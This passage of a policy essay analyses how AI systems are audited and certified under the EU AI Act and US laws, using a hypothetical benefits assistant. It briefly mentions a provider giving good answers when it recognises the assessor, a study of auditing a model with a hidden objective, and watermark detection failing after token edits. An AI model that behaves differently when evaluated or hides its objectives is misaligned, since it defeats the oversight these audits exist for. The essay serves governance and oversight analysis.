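The European Commission's *Annex VII*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets out what a notified body can see. Access widens in four steps:

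1. The assessor reads the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, she gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
3. She can ask the provider for more evidence or tests, and runs her own if the provider's don't satisfy her.
4. She can examine the trained model, including its parameters, if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. She has to give reasons, and trade-secret law still applies.

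This is more than the API access and interviews in the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. Putting data before weights also fits the evidence fairly well, because in the auditing game with a hidden objective, all three successful teams found the decisive documents in the training data.

The last condition is more troublesome, because a provider that recognises the assessor can give her good answers. Her tests will then look sufficient, and she will have little to put in a reasoned request. She could argue that no output test can settle the point in dispute, but the Act doesn't make clear whether that general argument is enough.

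The Commission can examine general-purpose models, such as the one the contractor rents, more easily because it doesn't have to exhaust every other method first. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce its power to evaluate these models, either to assess compliance when a provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts.

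However, an evaluation of the rented model would not cover the contractor's prompts, filters or rulebook. The contractor and the national authority would remain responsible for the finished assistant. The contractor therefore needs information from the developer, and the Act requires a written agreement between them specifying the necessary information and technical access. The Act separately requires the original provider of a system to help companies that turn it into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly ruled out that use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the written-agreement duty has no such exception. It is unclear whether a developer that forbids high-risk uses must still cooperate.

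### Annual audits in New York City, reports in California

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

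If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish a summary of the results, but it sets no pass mark and doesn't require the auditor to see code or weights. The auditor works from the tool's results. These usually come from past use, and so at least involve real applicants.

The annual deadline is easy to check, but the law doesn't define when an updated tool becomes a new one. A vendor could replace the model a week after the audit, and the employer could keep displaying the old figures for the rest of the year.

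Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Outsiders can't easily detect violations either, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. A missing report may mean that the employer broke the law or that it uses no covered tool.

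California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require an independent audit either. Both laws mainly produce public statements that someone can later compare with the facts, and neither certifies a model. The statements are useful because California prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

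### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the EU Act, a substantial modification is a change made after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change, even if the same customer keeps using it. CERRE notes that under the EU's general product guidance, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

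The definition is based on the effect of a change, not its size or technical type. This is sensible, because a one-line routing rule can matter more than a month of retraining. But it makes the definition awkward to apply, because the contractor has to test a new version to find out whether testing is required.

The Act is also ambiguous, because the definition requires that the change affects compliance, while *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, refers to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Under the recital's wording, the contractor needs a new assessment as soon as an effect on compliance is plausible. Under the definition, it can run its own test and continue without a new assessment if it finds no problem.

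Five changes to the assistant show how much room this leaves:

| Change | Does it call for a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| A new system prompt | Yes, if the assistant starts to decide claims; unclear if the prompt only alters its style |
| A rebuilt search index | Probably, if errors rise enough to break a requirement |
| A router that sends Polish to a smaller model | Probably, unless the first assessment covered that arrangement |
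| Lower numerical precision | Unclear without a test, and perhaps even with one |
| A filter active for one group | Probably, if the contractor adds it later and the group gets worse answers |

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, give the example of a rebuilt search index that raises a system's rate of invented answers from 4% to 9%. They claim the rebuild would never trigger a reassessment, because the weights stay the same. That seems to misread the law, which refers to changes to the system, and the index is part of the system. But they are probably right in practice. Engineers rebuild indexes routinely, and if nobody measures the error rate afterwards, nobody learns that a reassessment is required. In a service that gives 50,000 answers a month, the rise from 4% to 9% would mean 2,500 more invented answers each month.

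CERRE treats a swap of the underlying model as substantial or not depending on whether the first assessment anticipated it, which gives providers a reason to declare many possible changes in advance. The contractor might declare at the outset that the router may use any model in the developer's range. For systems that keep learning, the recital accepts planned changes only if the provider has also assessed them. It would be reasonable to require the same here, so that a model nobody tested in Polish does not count as part of the plan.

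Companies often test a new version by sending a random share of users to it and comparing the results. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a trial counts as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, though claimants sent to the new version receive its outputs either way.

When a developer changes a system's numerical precision, rounding can reverse some of its answers. The Act sets no general threshold for how many reversed answers affect compliance. The developer may also make the change without telling the contractor, unless their agreement requires notice.

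CERRE lists reconfigured filters among the changes that can alter a system's risks, and counts bias among the effects to look for. But a filter that was there from the start is not a modification, so the rule on changes won't help if the first assessment missed it because nobody tested the group it affects. In that case, the contractor would have been non-compliant from the first day.

Some writers prefer to measure the technical scale of a change. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg address the related question of when a company that customises a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider. They propose combining a computing-power threshold with a review of the risks the change creates. The risk review is essential because none of the five changes above involves significant training, so a computing-power threshold alone would miss them all. Hacker and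 Holweg class document retrieval as light customisation, yet warn that outdated maintenance documents could endanger workers.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of eight updates raises the assistant's serious error rate by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.4% to 1.2% in total. A sample of 1,000 would not reveal any single increase, but together they push the rate above the 1% ceiling. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments of accumulated updates, while warning about the cost. (Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appears, though the views in the paper are its author's alone.) A cheaper safeguard would be to compare every update with the version the auditor tested, instead of with last month's.

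CERRE also asks for lists of changes that do and don't qualify, like those for medical software. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines. Until clear guidelines exist, a contractor that assesses itself also makes the first judgment on whether a change requires a new assessment. If a notified body does the assessment, the contractor must report any intended change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate.

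### What a certificate has to name

These rules work only if someone can later tell what the auditor tested. Annex VII requires a certificate to include any conditions on its validity and the data needed to identify the system. That data could be just a product name and version number, which would not reveal a changed prompt.

*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, October 2026) goes into much more detail, proposing a certificate for the hidden marks that the EU Act requires in AI-generated content. The certificate would name the versions of the model, the sampler that draws its tokens, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and the detector that looks for the mark. It would also give the secret key's period of use, the languages and lengths of text tested, the decoding settings and an expiry date. A material change to the generator, tokenizer, detector or calibration would create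 a new version. The certificate would be a technical record, with no official status as proof of conformity.

Their simulations show why the detail matters. A detector set to miss the mark in about 10% of unedited marked texts missed it in 80% to 99.8% after 15% of the tokens were replaced at random. Two groups of texts had identical length and editing, but 5% of results were inconclusive in one and 52% in the other, because the second group's text was more predictable. A certificate that named only the length and the amount of editing would not have distinguished the two groups. Real editing is messier than random replacement, so the exact figures may not carry over.

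For the benefits assistant, a comparable certificate would need at least these entries:

| Part | What to name |
|---|---|
| Model | The developer's exact version, any adapter and the numerical precision |
| Instructions and sources | Fingerprints of the system prompt, rulebook and search index |
| Routing and filters | Every model the router can choose, and the groups each rule or filter affects |
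| Delivery | Decoding settings, app version and telephone software |
| Test | Dates, languages, source of the questions, sample size, errors found and grading method |
| Permitted changes | For example, new benefit rates, with the check that must follow each one |
| End | An expiry date and the events that suspend the certificate sooner |

The fingerprints are useful only if the contractor also keeps the files. For the rented model, the contractor may be able to record only a name, so the developer would have to promise that the name always refers to the same weights and settings.

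A complete list also makes violations easier to prove. An inspector who finds a filter for one group that isn't listed in the certificate doesn't have to argue about how much harm the filter did, just as an undeclared device in a car's emission controls is a violation in itself. Delbianco and colleagues propose attaching a signed report to each result from their detector, with a link to the certificate and a statement of whether the text falls within the tested range. The assistant could similarly warn a claimant that nobody has tested it on her kind of question.

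### Fixed terms, triggers and continuous checks

A fixed term is the easiest expiry rule to administer. New York City's audits are valid for a year, and EU certificates from notified bodies can last up to four years for Annex III systems. Both terms are long for an AI service. If important changes come at random, once every two months on average, a one-year certificate describes the running service for about 17% of its term, and a four-year certificate for about 4%.

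Event-triggered certification ends the certificate when the service changes. This fits the problem better, but the auditor may never hear of a change, particularly one the developer makes behind its API. A new benefit rate can also make the assistant's answers wrong even though the assistant hasn't changed. Event triggers can also discourage improvements. If each of six changes a year requires caseworkers to grade 1,000 answers at three minutes each, grading will take 300 hours a year, and a contractor that has to pay for those hours may leave a known fault in place.

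Continuous certification relies on regular checks of live answers. Suppose caseworkers grade 50 random answers a week, and two or more serious errors raise an alarm. If the true error rate rises to 2%, twice the ceiling, the alarm takes just under four weeks on average to go off. At 0.4%, well within the ceiling, there is still a 60% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger sample, not to immediate withdrawal. The weekly sample would also contain only two or three questions in Polish, far too few to protect the claimants who ask them.

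The three approaches fail in different circumstances, so combining them makes sense. The assistant's certificate could expire after a year, or immediately if the contractor makes a change to the model or routing that isn't on the permitted list. Until then, it could depend on a weekly sample with extra questions in Polish. Someone other than the contractor should draw that sample.
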